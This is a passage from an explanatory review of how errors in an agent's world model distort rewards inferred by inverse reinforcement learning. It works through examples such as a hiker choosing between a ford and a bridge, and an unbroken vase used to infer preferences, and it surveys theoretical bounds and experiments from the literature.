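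*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of such an error. It compares methods that learn from demonstrations under one fixed set of dynamics with methods that select the dynamics for each new demonstration. The two perform about equally well over 100 demonstrations when all the dynamics reveal the same information about the reward, but the fixed methods increasingly stall as the dynamics become more varied. The bias in these experiments comes from having only one training environment, so it would occur even with a perfect world model, and model error would add to it.

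### Thirty small errors

A small error in a world model can cause almost this much trouble if it compounds over many steps. Suppose the ford is a line of 30 stones, and the hiker can't turn back. Each step succeeds with probability 0.97, but the agent's model predicts 0.99. A one-step test would show an error of only two percentage points. But the true chance of getting across is 0.97³⁰, or 0.40, and the model's estimate is 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. With 10 at stake, the inferred reward for setting out shifts by 3.4, nearly as much as before.

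The agent may instead spread the error over the individual steps. The formula then assigns the hiker a small distaste for each step, equal to 0.02 times the value of reaching the next stone. This distaste rises from 0.08 on the first stone to 0.20 on the last, where the hiker has most to lose. None of these numbers looks alarming, but when each is weighted by the model's probability that the hiker gets that far, they add up to the same 3.4.

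With these probabilities, the shift peaks at 3.9 for a crossing of 54 stones. It shrinks for longer crossings because the real chance of getting across is already close to zero and the model's predicted chance gradually falls toward it.

### Which false tastes to expect

The ford example shows the simplest mistake, in which the agent overlooks a risk and infers that the hiker dislikes fording. An agent that overestimates a risk makes the opposite mistake. If it believed that the ford worked only 10% of the time, it would infer that the hiker enjoys fording, and it would put the value of that enjoyment at (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4. An agent with an overcautious model can therefore mistake ordinary people for thrill-seekers.

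A different error occurs when the model omits what a person's options can achieve. Suppose the agent's model doesn't predict that any action will get the hiker across the river. The formula then gives fording a reward of 5 and walking over the bridge a reward of 6, so she seems to enjoy wading and bridges for their own sake, regardless of the far bank. If the agent can adjust only its estimate of how much she values the far bank, her choices provide no information about that value, because no action in the model leads there. An agent using a method that favours small weights will then infer that she is indifferent to reaching the far bank, even though that is her goal.

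Standard IRL does not compare the world model's predictions with what happened, so the agent does not notice its mistake when the hiker turns up on the other side. In the derivation by Gleave and Toyer, the likelihood of a recorded trajectory includes the probability of each transition, but these probabilities do not depend on the reward, so they do not affect which reward fits best. The method can therefore fit a reward to a crossing that has zero probability under its world model.

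The agent may also infer the wrong goal if it assumes that a person considered options she didn't have or didn't notice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The robot would reach the same conclusion if its world model wrongly predicted that the cheaper packet was in stock, even if the shopper noticed everything on the shelf.

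Freedman and colleagues also simulated the problem in a grid containing lava. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. Its beliefs about her reward were therefore badly wrong, and acting on them earned 0.67 less reward than acting on a correct inference. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2. In their randomised tests, most mistakes of this kind did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, but a few cases led to very large losses.

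They point out that a robot can easily detect a mismatch when someone makes a choice its model ruled out, and they recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default. This helps with options missing from the model, as long as the robot checks for them, but not with options that exist only in the model, because nobody ever takes them.

An agent can also mistake accidents for choices. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang et al., 2020) gives a small example with two actions. The first leads to a good place, except when an accident leads to a bad place, say 10% of the time. The second always leads to the bad place. The expert always picks the first. A learner in a world without accidents tries to match how often the expert is in each place, and can only do so by deliberately choosing the second action 10% of the time.

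The inference method can produce the same confusion even when the world model is perfect. The older maximum entropy method, which lacks the causal correction, scores whole trajectories by their total reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that this makes an action's value its reward plus the logarithm of the average of exp(V). For a ford that works half the time, this comes to log(½e¹⁰ + ½), or 9.3, where the correct value is 5. The method in effect treats the hiker as able to guarantee a successful crossing for a penalty of log 2, or about 0.7. An agent using it would infer a distaste of 4.3, slightly more than the agent that believed the ford works 90% of the time. The survey attributes the error to an implicit assumption that the person can influence how chance events turn out.

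### Matching feature counts

Many IRL methods describe the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, countable things such as arrivals on the far bank or crossings by the ford. They look for weights under which a simulated person produces the same average counts as the real one. At each step, the method uses the world model to simulate behaviour under the current weights, compares the simulated counts with those observed in the world, and raises the weight of any feature that the real person produces more often.

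When the demonstrations follow the same transition function as the agent's model, this procedure is equivalent to finding the weights that make the observed choices most likely. Gleave and Toyer show that the equivalence depends on this condition. Without it, the two methods can give different wrong answers.

They still agree on how the hiker feels about fording. The agent observes that she fords 27% of the time, and the simulated share matches this when the weight is −4. But suppose the agent already knows that she is neutral about fording and wants to find out how much she values the far bank, x. The bridge's advantage over the ford is now x − 4 − 0.9x, and the agent infers from her choices that this equals 1. The most likely value is therefore x = 50, five times the truth. The agent concludes that she must be desperate to get across, because she pays for a bridge when it believes the ford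 is nearly safe.

Feature matching reaches the opposite conclusion, that the hiker is trying as hard as she can to avoid crossing the river. In reality, she arrives on 87% of her attempts, because some of her fordings fail. But in the world model, even someone who always fords arrives 90% of the time. Every simulated person therefore arrives too often, whatever the weight, so the method keeps lowering the weight past zero and never settles on a value.

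In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) identify the source of the disagreement. The likelihood equals the feature-matching objective plus a term that averages Σ (P̂ − P)V over the states and actions that the person visits. The same quantity, with the opposite sign, distorts the reward. They drop this term because the remaining objective is easier to compute, and prove that it stays close to the likelihood if the world model is accurate on the visited states and actions. Their guarantee concerns how well the inferred reward explains the demonstrations, but in the hiker example a reward explains the behaviour perfectly and is still wrong by 4.

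When a weight never settles, engineers can at least see that something is wrong. Viano and colleagues compare the ranks of two matrices to test whether any policy in the learner's world can match the expert's counts. The test checks whether a set of linear equations has a solution, but not whether that solution consists of valid probabilities. The hiker's case would pass, because its equations have a solution in which she fords 135% of the time.

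### When a restricted reward exposes the misfit

If the reward function is unrestricted, the agent can always find one that fits the human's behaviour, even when its world model is wrong. It can notice a problem only if the reward function has fewer free parameters than the number of constraints the behaviour places on it.

One common restriction is to let the reward depend only on where someone is, not on what she does there. Such a reward can represent that she values the far bank, but not that she dislikes fording. Viano and colleagues adopt this restriction because how good an action is depends on the dynamics, so a reward for the action itself should not carry over to a world with different dynamics. Cao and colleagues work out when such a reward can fit a person's behaviour. There is one equation for each action in each state but only one unknown per state, so most behaviour will not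 satisfy all the equations. If the person's reward has this form, the equations have a solution under the true dynamics but usually have none under a wrong model. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise for cases without an exact solution. A large remaining error can be a sign that the model is wrong, which engineers will miss if they use the compromise without checking the error.

With a single river, the agent can't detect its error even if x is the only free number, because x = 50 fits perfectly. A second river can expose the error. Suppose its ford works 80% of the time, the agent's model has this right, and the bridge again costs 4. The hiker values this ford at 8 and the bridge at 6, so she fords 88% of the time. If the far bank were worth 50 to her, the ford would be worth 40 and the bridge 46, and she would almost never ford. No single value fits both rivers, since the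 first implies 50 and the second implies 10.

This check works because the model is wrong about only one of the fords. Suppose instead that it understates every risk by a factor of five, so that a 50% chance of failure becomes 10% and a 20% chance becomes 4%. Then x = 50 fits both rivers exactly, and would fit any number of others. Restricting the reward exposes only errors that no allowed reward can compensate for, and a reward that assumes the person cares more about the outcome can compensate for a model that understates every risk by the same factor.

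Watching someone in a second environment can provide a similar check without restricting the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward, but there may be no reward that fits the behaviour in both. Wrong models will usually lead to that result if each state offers enough actions. When the environments are too similar, however, the equations are badly conditioned, and small errors in the estimated policies or transition functions cause large errors in the reward.

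Nor does a misfit identify its cause, since the hiker may simply have an exaggerated idea of how dangerous the first ford is.

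## How far the inferred goal can lie from the true one

The dislike of fording that the agent attributed to the hiker was off by 4 because the agent's model was badly wrong about the ford. Some theorems support the expectation that a nearly correct model produces a nearly correct goal, while others show that this can't be guaranteed. The two sets of results are compatible because they measure error in different ways and make different assumptions about how much can be at stake.

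### Measuring the distance between two goals

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them. Scaling up every reward leaves a person's best plan unchanged but can make the difference between the two functions arbitrarily large. A reward function and its negative rank all plans in opposite order, but the difference between them is tiny if the rewards are tiny. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses the *STARC distance* (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which depends only on how the two reward functions rank policies.

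The distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between two vectors, one for each reward. To find a reward's vector, one considers all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, takes the one with the smallest Euclidean length, and scales it to length 1.

Suppose a canteen offers soup, salad and a sandwich every day, whatever people chose the day before, and a regular customer values them at 2, 1 and 0. In a world this simple, subtracting the average gives the smallest version of the reward, which is 1, 0 and −1. A reward of 104, 102 and 100 becomes 2, 0 and −2, which gives the same arrow once both are scaled to the same length, so its distance from the true reward is 0. Swapping the values of soup and salad gives a distance of 0.5, and reversing the whole order gives 1. A reward of zero for everything is 0.5 away, because its arrow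 has no length.

Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as a very large distance at which rewards are nearly orthogonal. But under their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. An agent can still make a serious mistake when the rewards are closer than orthogonal, for example by confusing someone's two favourite dishes.

The STARC distance also limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Suppose the agent replaces one plan with another because the new plan scores higher under the inferred reward. The person's loss, as a share of the gap between her best and worst plans, is at most a constant times the distance. For any two rewards, there is also a switch of this kind for which her loss is at least some smaller constant times the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small, at least in the environment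 whose transition function was used to compute the distance.

### Why a nearly correct model gives no guarantee

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed transition function is wrong anywhere, IRL cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies. The result holds for any behavioural model that S'-redistribution leaves unchanged, including all the standard ones. It covers only exact agreement, and they presumed that a nearly correct transition function would still give similar optimal policies. Their 2024 theorem shows that IRL cannot guarantee this either. However small the error in the transition function, IRL cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, whichever transition function one uses to measure it.

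An agent could match that guarantee without watching anyone. If it concluded that every person is indifferent to everything, its answer would never be more than 0.5 from the truth.

The reason is S'-redistribution, which keeps the average reward for every state and action the same:

Σ T(s'|s,a) R₁(s,a,s') = Σ T(s'|s,a) R₂(s,a,s')

These averages depend on T, so two rewards can be equivalent in the agent's model and very different in reality. Suppose the bus passenger has even odds of getting a seat, but the agent's model puts the chance at 51%. The agent correctly infers that a ride is worth −2 to her on average. A reward of −2 for either outcome fits her behaviour, but so does −5,000 for sitting and 5,200 for standing, because 0.51 × (−5,000) + 0.49 × 5,200 = −2. At the real odds, this second reward makes a ride worth 100, and an agent acting on it would keep her on the bus all day. A reward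 of 4,800 for sitting and −5,000 for standing also averages −2 in the model, but −100 in reality.

With even larger numbers, the bus ride outweighs everything else, so the two extreme rewards rank plans in nearly opposite order and the distance between them approaches 1. The true reward must then be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. A more accurate model would have the same problem, because if it put the chance of a seat at 50.1%, the numbers would only have to be about ten times larger.

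Skalse and Abate also give an example that does not need large numbers. A robot moves on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and it slips in the same way in the other directions. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both have the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 under both functions, so they produce the same behaviour. Without slipping, as in the agent's model, the robot would go right under the first function and left under the second.

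The definition behind the theorem is strict, since one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, and a reward of 5,200 for standing on a bus may seem contrived. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that the problem isn't limited to people with strange goals, because for every true reward, there is another that fits equally well under one transition function and is very different under the other. Skalse and Abate also expect little improvement from making the algorithm prefer certain rewards. In the bus example, though, a preference for small numbers would work, because it selects −2 for either outcome, which is correct at any odds.

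### Rewards that ignore the outcome

Making the reward depend only on the state and the action rules out the extreme bus rewards. The reward is then the same for sitting and standing, so S'-redistribution cannot change it and the proof no longer applies. Skalse and Abate accept that a behavioural model might tolerate some errors in the transition function under this restriction. They still think the overall picture is mostly unchanged, because a model can lack this tolerance even where the proof does not apply. They also note that a form of potential shaping remains.

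The hiker's choice shows how shaping brings the problem back. Her ford really works half the time, and the agent's model puts its chance of success at ½ + δ. The agent knows that the bridge costs her 4, but has to infer both the value x of the far bank and her taste w for fording. From her choices, it learns that the bridge leads the ford by 1. Inside the model, the bridge is worth x − 4 and the ford w + (½ + δ)x, so every x fits her behaviour perfectly as long as

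w = (½ − δ)x − 5

In the real world, the ford is worth only w + ½x. Substituting for w, the inferred reward makes the real bridge lead by 1 + δx. When the model is right, δ is zero and the bridge leads by 1 for every x, so it doesn't matter that the agent cannot determine x. When the model is wrong, the rewards that fit disagree about the real crossings:

| Inferred value of the far bank | Model: ford works 50% of the time | 51% | 60% | 90% |
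|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the true value) | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −3 |
| −200 | 1 | −1 | −19 | −79 |

Each entry is the bridge's real lead over the ford under a reward that explains the hiker's behaviour perfectly. An error of one percentage point can put the ford ahead, but only if the agent infers a value below −100 for the far bank. Restricting the reward to states and actions therefore does not restore the guarantee in this example.

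For the Boltzmann-rational model, Skalse and Abate also derive a condition that any restricted set of rewards must meet for the inferred ranking to be exactly right. For every reward in the set, the error in the transition function must change behaviour in the same way as a different value of β would. Few errors do this. With the true reward, the 90% model predicts that the ford leads by 3, and no positive β would put the bridge ahead.

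When the model is wrong, there is usually no reward depending only on the state that fits the behaviour. Skalse and Abate count this as a failure too, since their definition requires the assumed model to be able to explain whatever the person might do. But in this kind of failure, the inferred goal depends on how the algorithm trades off equations it cannot all satisfy, and the theorem does not show how far that goal will be from the true one.

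### Bounds that shrink with the model's error

If the agent already knows that the far bank is worth 10, only the first row of the table remains. The bridge's lead is then 1 + 10δ, so an error of one percentage point changes it by 0.1. The order reverses only if the model puts the ford's chance of success below 40%. The positive results also limit how much reward is at stake, usually by assuming a maximum reward, and differ mainly in what they bound.

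Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, bound the distance between rewards. Let R_max be the largest possible size of a reward, |S| the number of states, and ε the fraction of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. For every reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal in the real world, they show that some reward makes it optimal in the model and differs nowhere by more than

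γ|S|εR_max/(1 − γ)

This bound goes to zero with ε, but slowly. With 100 states, γ = 0.99 and 1% of the probability misplaced, it is 99 times the largest possible reward. The formula for how the reward absorbs the model's error gives a tighter bound. The shift is at most γ times the misplaced probability times the range of V, which gives 2γεR_max/(1 − γ), or about twice the largest reward in this example. For both bounds, ε has to cover the actions that the expert avoids. An average over the expert's own actions would miss a large error about a ford that nobody uses.

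The bound also holds for at least one reward that fits, but not necessarily for all of them. In the 51% column of the table, one such reward has x = 10 and is nearly right, while another has x = −200 and reverses the hiker's preference. Zhan and colleagues guarantee that a good reward exists, but Skalse and Abate prove that bad ones can also exist. An agent needs a further reason to pick the good one, such as independent evidence about the value of the far bank.

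A second theorem by Zhan and colleagues bounds the difference between the value of the expert's policy in the real world under the true reward and the value of the learned policy in the model under the inferred reward. Errors in the model and the reward can cancel in this comparison, as they did when the agent predicted the hiker's choices perfectly even though it had both wrong. A small difference therefore doesn't show that the inferred reward would still work with a better model.

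Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, bound the error in a single inferred reward when the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Like Skalse and Abate, they start with a negative result. For any problem with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward the agent gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The construction changes the person's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

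The positive result requires the log-probability of every action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which rules out such people. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. The result also requires that only one reward fits best. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how strongly concave the function is.

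Hong and colleagues show that when a person has false beliefs about how the world works, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max·Δ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and Δ is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the transition probabilities the person believes and those the agent assumes. Their calculation only compares behaviour under two transition functions, so it applies equally when the person is right and the agent is wrong. Because the bound is on the squared error in the reward, the agent has to cut Δ to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself.

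The constant c can be very small. Suppose the agent knows that the hiker is neutral about fording and infers only the value x of the far bank, using the model in which the ford works 90% of the time. In that model the two crossings are almost equally likely to succeed, so the agent can learn little about x from her choice, and c is at most 0.0005. Even if the divergence between real and assumed behaviour were only 0.01, the bound would allow an error of more than 6 in x. In this example the divergence is far larger, and the agent infers that x is 50 when it is actually 10.

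Zeng and colleagues bound the error in a likelihood instead. The simplified objective that they use in place of the log-likelihood differs from it by at most

γC/(1 − γ) × (average model error)

where C is a constant that depends on the largest allowed reward. The model error is the total difference between real and predicted transition probabilities, averaged over the states and actions that the expert visits. For discrete problems, they also calculate how many recorded transitions are enough to bring the loss in log-likelihood below a chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many.

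Averaging a model's error over the expert's visits hides the errors that matter most for inferring goals. If the bridge were worth 5 more to the hiker than the ford, she would ford about once in 150 crossings. If the model put the ford's success at 90% instead of 50%, its total error for fording would be 0.8, but the average over her choices would be only about 0.005. Even if the value of the far bank were known, the inferred taste for fording would be wrong by 4. A likelihood bound would not reveal this error either, because the reward with the false distaste fits her choices perfectly.

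Viano and colleagues consider an expert that acts under one transition function and a learner that acts under another. The learner infers a reward from the expert's demonstrations and then acts on it. The paper's upper bound on the resulting loss in performance grows in proportion to the largest difference between the two transition functions.

### Close decisions

Limiting the size of rewards is still not enough to guarantee a small STARC distance. Suppose the far bank is worth 10 and the agent knows it, but the bridge is better than the ford by only 0.01. If the agent's model underestimates the ford's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, the ford is better by 0.01 under the inferred reward. If this is the only decision in the world, the agent has reversed the ranking and the STARC distance is 1, even though the hiker loses only 0.01 by following the agent's advice.

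Both descriptions of the error are correct. The STARC distance measures loss relative to the gap between the best and worst plans, which is only 0.01 here. The bounds that assume a maximum reward use absolute error, so they count a reversed preference between nearly equal options as a small mistake. The STARC distance depends on the model's error multiplied by the stakes and divided by the size of the differences that drive the person's decisions. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, this ratio of stakes to differences can grow without limit.

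Skalse and Abate prove a related result that holds even when the world model is correct. If the agent's estimate of a person's policy is even slightly wrong, no continuous behavioural model can guarantee any STARC distance below 1. Someone who very slightly prefers the bridge behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers the ford. Assuming that people's rewards have some minimum overall size doesn't help, because adding the same large potential-shaping term to both rewards makes them large but leaves the part that affects decisions as small as before.

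An absolute bound is more reassuring if the agent will face the same decisions as the person it watched. Hong and colleagues point out that the dynamics of a new environment can amplify small differences between the true and inferred rewards, so they bound the error in the reward parameters but not the agent's performance in other environments. In a new environment, for example, the agent might use the hiker's inferred preference to decide which of the two crossings to build on a thousand rivers.

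### Measured errors

Experiments have mostly found that inferred goals become gradually less accurate as models do. Hong and colleagues tested three small grid worlds in which a simulated person moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time but believes this happens less often. She can stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go past lava to a goal worth more. The more she underestimates the risk, the more often she heads for the goal. The agent must infer the goal's value without knowing about her mistake. In all three worlds, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between her real behaviour and the behaviour the agent assumed. For the same error in the transition probabilities, it grew faster in one world than in the others, so the size of a model's error does not by itself determine the error in the goal.

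The same pattern appeared in a game in which players land a spacecraft and the agent infers the position of the landing pad. In one version, a simulated player misjudged how much the engines accelerate the craft. Another version used recordings of ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the policy the agent assumed the players followed came closer to one trained to imitate these people, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

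These encouraging results come from favourable conditions. Each experiment left only one number for the agent to infer, so the agent could not shift reward between outcomes or add potential shaping. The experiments are comparable to the cases in the first row of the table. An agent that infers a neural-network reward with thousands of parameters has many more ways to fit the same behaviour.

Zhan and colleagues tested richer rewards on simulated robots, using a method that builds the learned transition model into the reward. They report a roughly linear relationship between the model's error and the loss in performance. With 1,000 expert demonstrations and no added noise, their method came within 3% of the expert's score, or exceeded it, on four of five tasks. On the fifth, which used a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, it scored 6,510 against the expert's 13,499. DAC, an imitation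 method without a world model, scored 10,102. Zhan and colleagues suggest their model could not fully capture the robot's dynamics and its errors compounded. When they added random noise to the same robot's movements, their method scored 1,163, slightly ahead of both DAC and the expert.

All these scores measure how well the robot runs, not how close the inferred reward is to the true one. The method also uses the learned model to generate practice data for the robot, so a low score on HalfCheetah could come from a poorly inferred reward, poor practice data or both.

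Viano and colleagues tried to make the learner less sensitive to the mismatch. Their robust version of maximum causal entropy IRL gives an imaginary opponent control over some of the learner's actions during training, so the learner has to find behaviour that works despite this interference. Its performance was more stable than the standard method's when the expert's and learner's dynamics differed, in both discrete and continuous tasks. This protects the learner from acting badly on a wrong reward, but it does not identify which part of the reward is wrong.

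## Backward models and preferences inferred from the state people leave behind

The agents described so far watched people act. A robot that arrives in a new home has no recordings of the owner, but it can see her full bookshelves and an unbroken vase. She has lived among these things for years, so their condition is evidence of what she cares about. To use that evidence, the robot has to predict backward from the home's current state to the events that produced it.

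### Why the past depends on who was acting

A forward model can ignore who is acting, but a backward model cannot. By Bayes' rule, if someone took action a and arrived in state s', the probability that she came from s is

p(s|a,s') ∝ T(s'|s,a) · π(a|s) · p(s)

Here p(s) is how often people are in s just beforehand. The forward model supplies only the first factor. The second is the person's policy, and the third, p(s), depends on where people tend to start.

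Suppose the river path leads to the bridge from both Ana's corner and the railway station. Of the commuters, 80% start at the corner and 75% of those take the path, while 20% start at the station and 25% of those take it. A commuter who reached the bridge by the path therefore came from the corner with probability 0.6/0.65, or 92%. Of the tourists, 20% start at the corner and 80% at the station, and half of each group take the path, so the same probability for a tourist is only 20%. A backward model trained on commuters would be wrong about tourists however much data it had, even though the streets are the same for both groups.

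This makes goal inference circular, because the person's policy depends on the goal the agent is trying to infer. Each time the agent revises its estimate of the goal, its beliefs about the past should change too. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) describe what may be a related problem in an agent learning to cross a grid of four rooms. A backward model helped at first, but later in training the agent did slightly worse than one that replayed real experience. They suspect the model was slow to adjust away from the agent's early behavior, when long, clumsy episodes produced most of the data.

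If only one earlier state could have led to the present one, the first factor is zero for every other earlier state, and the dependence on the person disappears.

### Lost pasts and growing errors

Several pasts often lead to the same present. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (Edwards, Downs and Davidson, 2018) gives the example of an agent next to a wall. The agent may have just stepped there, or it may have been there already and bumped into the wall. If the two are equally likely, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts their average, half a square away from the wall, where the agent never was. The paper's remedy is to predict a probability for each possible change.

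Pasts can also become hard to tell apart without merging completely. Suppose every forward step shrinks the gap between two walkers to 0.9 of its size. This keeps errors small in a forward rollout, but going backward, each step has to divide by 0.9. An error in the present grows to 2.9 times its size after ten steps back and 24 times after 30. If the model also adds a new error of ten metres at each step, the same recurrence that bounds forward error gives:

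| Steps | Largest error forward | Largest error backward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 metres | 168 metres |
| 30 | 96 metres | 2 kilometres |

The more strongly a system's different starting states converge, the easier it is to predict the system's future and the harder it is to infer its past.

A learned backward model can avoid this growth by predicting nearly the same average past for every present state. Its errors then stay moderate, but its predictions carry little information about what happened. *Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) describes how such a collapse can go unnoticed. Scheinker trained a single network to run either forward or backward in time on magnetised gas, turbulent mixing of astrophysical gas, and videos of faces. All three systems lose information as they evolve, so the network's backward predictions are statistical guesses learned from data. To check a forecast,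 one runs the network forward and then backward, and measures how far the result is from the starting state. For the magnetised gas, this discrepancy closely tracked the true error among forecasts of the same length, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. But a small discrepancy is proof of a good forecast only if the backward model is accurate and maps different states to different pasts. If it maps a right forecast and a wrong one to the same past, both forecasts pass the check.

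Another approach is to build a model whose steps never merge states. Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *LeHami*, point out that an ordinary network may shrink the gap between two states by 1% per step, which is barely visible over the eight steps used in training but leaves only 60% of the gap after 50. Their model instead follows the equations of Hamiltonian mechanics, so a cloud of states can shrink in one direction only if it stretches in another. To run the model backward, one flips the sign of the time step and replays the actions in reverse order. It then recovers earlier video frames as accurately as it predicts later ones. This suits swinging pendulums, whose real motion also preserves the volume of such a cloud, but it suits a home less well, because a ball that has rolled to a stop could have come from almost anywhere. The method also needs a record of the actions, which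 the robot in a new home does not have.

### How accurate backward models are

Most experiments with backward models date from 2018 to 2021 and use the models to help an agent learn a task whose reward is already known, rather than to infer preferences. Starting from a valuable state, the model generates routes that could have led there, and the agent learns from those routes. These papers usually report how well the agent did at the task, not how accurate the generated routes were.

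Lai, Shen and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy of forward and backward models in *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization*. On data held back from training, which direction was harder to predict depended on the task. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the backward error was so much larger that they had to make backward rollouts shorter than forward ones, whereas in most other tasks they used equal lengths. They also compared a forward rollout with a pair of rollouts half as long, which started in the middle of the same trajectory and ran in opposite directions. The pair had much less error on both tasks they tested. Their theory explains the advantage: if the two models are about equally accurate, the error term grows with the length of the longer rollout instead of the combined length of both. An agent that sees only the end of a person's activity cannot split the rollout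 this way, because every step it has to reconstruct comes before the state it observes.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that backward models were about as accurate as forward ones, or somewhat worse, but that backward rollouts were far more useful for learning. On a U-shaped maze where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the agent scored 140 with backward rollouts and 8 with forward ones. The recorded data contained no collisions with walls, so forward rollouts went straight through the walls to the goal. A backward rollout always ends in a recorded state, which limits how far it can mislead the agent.

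Goyal, Brakel and colleagues (2018), in *Recall Traces*, limited their backward rollouts to between 10 and 50 steps, depending on the robot, because longer ones increasingly depart from what the agent could do from its real starting point. They trained the backward model only on the agent's most successful trajectories, so by Bayes' rule it describes how a successful agent would have reached a state. This is useful for learning a task, but it would bias an agent that infers goals, because people who reached a state by accident would seem to have intended it.

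A backward model's invented routes can do little harm even when they are wrong. In *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning*, the model at first has data only from near the start of a maze, but it has to predict steps near the goal. Its early routes are likely to pass through walls, but they still lead the agent toward the goal, and the model learns where a wall is when the agent runs into it. With ten invented steps at a time, the agent learned faster than a standard method on large grids. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that a bad forward prediction corrupts the agent's estimate for a real state, while a bad backward prediction corrupts the estimate for an imaginary state that may resemble no real one.

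Neither protection applies to goal inference. The agent uses the imaginary states as evidence about the person, and it cannot observe the past to check where the walls were.

### The unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of inferring people's preferences from the state of their environment. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been moving around the room. Most careless routes across the room would have broken it, so she probably wants it intact, and the robot should go around it.

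The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that Alice follows the maximum causal entropy model. For each candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state. It then looks for the reward that makes this total largest, with some preference for small weights. RLSP can compute the sum exactly in a small grid world.

This requires knowing the transition function, because otherwise the robot can't tell what Alice is responsible for. One of the test rooms contains a toy train that runs around a track by itself. RLSP correctly infers that Alice doesn't care where the train is, since it would have moved regardless of what she wanted. If the robot's world model assumed that trains move only when someone pushes them, the robot could conclude that Alice had put the train there on purpose.

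Errors about the past also multiply. Suppose that Alice has a 20% chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room if she doesn't care about it, and never breaks it if she does. After 20 crossings, an intact vase favours the explanation that she cares by 1/0.8²⁰, or 87 to 1. If the robot's world model puts the chance of breakage at 2%, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1, which is very weak evidence. The robot would be almost as unsure if it had the right chance of breakage but believed that Alice had crossed the room only twice.

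Shah and colleagues tested how the robot's inferences change with how long it assumes Alice has been acting. If the assumed time was too short, the robot remained unsure of her goals. If it was too long, the robot inferred more strongly what to avoid, but less strongly what to do. For example, if Alice has picked two apples in a few minutes, she probably wants apples. But if the robot believes that she had 100 time steps to pick them, it concludes that she can't have wanted them much.

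Uncertainty about where Alice started was less of a problem and sometimes helped. When the robot knew her starting point, it wrongly inferred that she liked carpets, because the few routes consistent with the evidence happened to cross them. When it considered every possible starting point, this error nearly disappeared. The robot also learned to protect a vase that it had previously been willing to break, far from Alice's usual route.

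### Simulating the past with learned models

Summing over every possible past is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles and speeds. Lindner and colleagues therefore sample pasts using learned models. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and finds the weights by repeating four steps:

1. Start from the observed state. The inverse policy predicts the last action, and the backward model predicts the state before that action. Repeat this T times to produce an invented past.
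2. Return to the earliest invented state and simulate a person acting forward from there for T steps. Her policy is the one that the current reward implies, and a simulator of the real environment determines what her actions lead to.
3. Add up the features along each of the two trajectories. Subtract the forward total from the backward total, and move the reward weights in the direction of the difference.
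4. Retrain the policy and the inverse policy for the new reward.

Suppose the robot currently guesses that Alice likes breaking vases. The invented past leads up to an intact vase, so the vase is intact throughout. In the forward simulation, Alice breaks it almost at once. The robot therefore updates its estimate of Alice's reward, raising it for intact vases and lowering it for broken ones. The updates stop when Alice collects the same features, on average, in the forward simulation as in the invented past.

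In the robot experiments, the features come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into 30 numbers. Lindner and colleagues did not let the algorithm learn features from the observed state, because a single state contains so little information that the algorithm might assign reward only to being in exactly that state.

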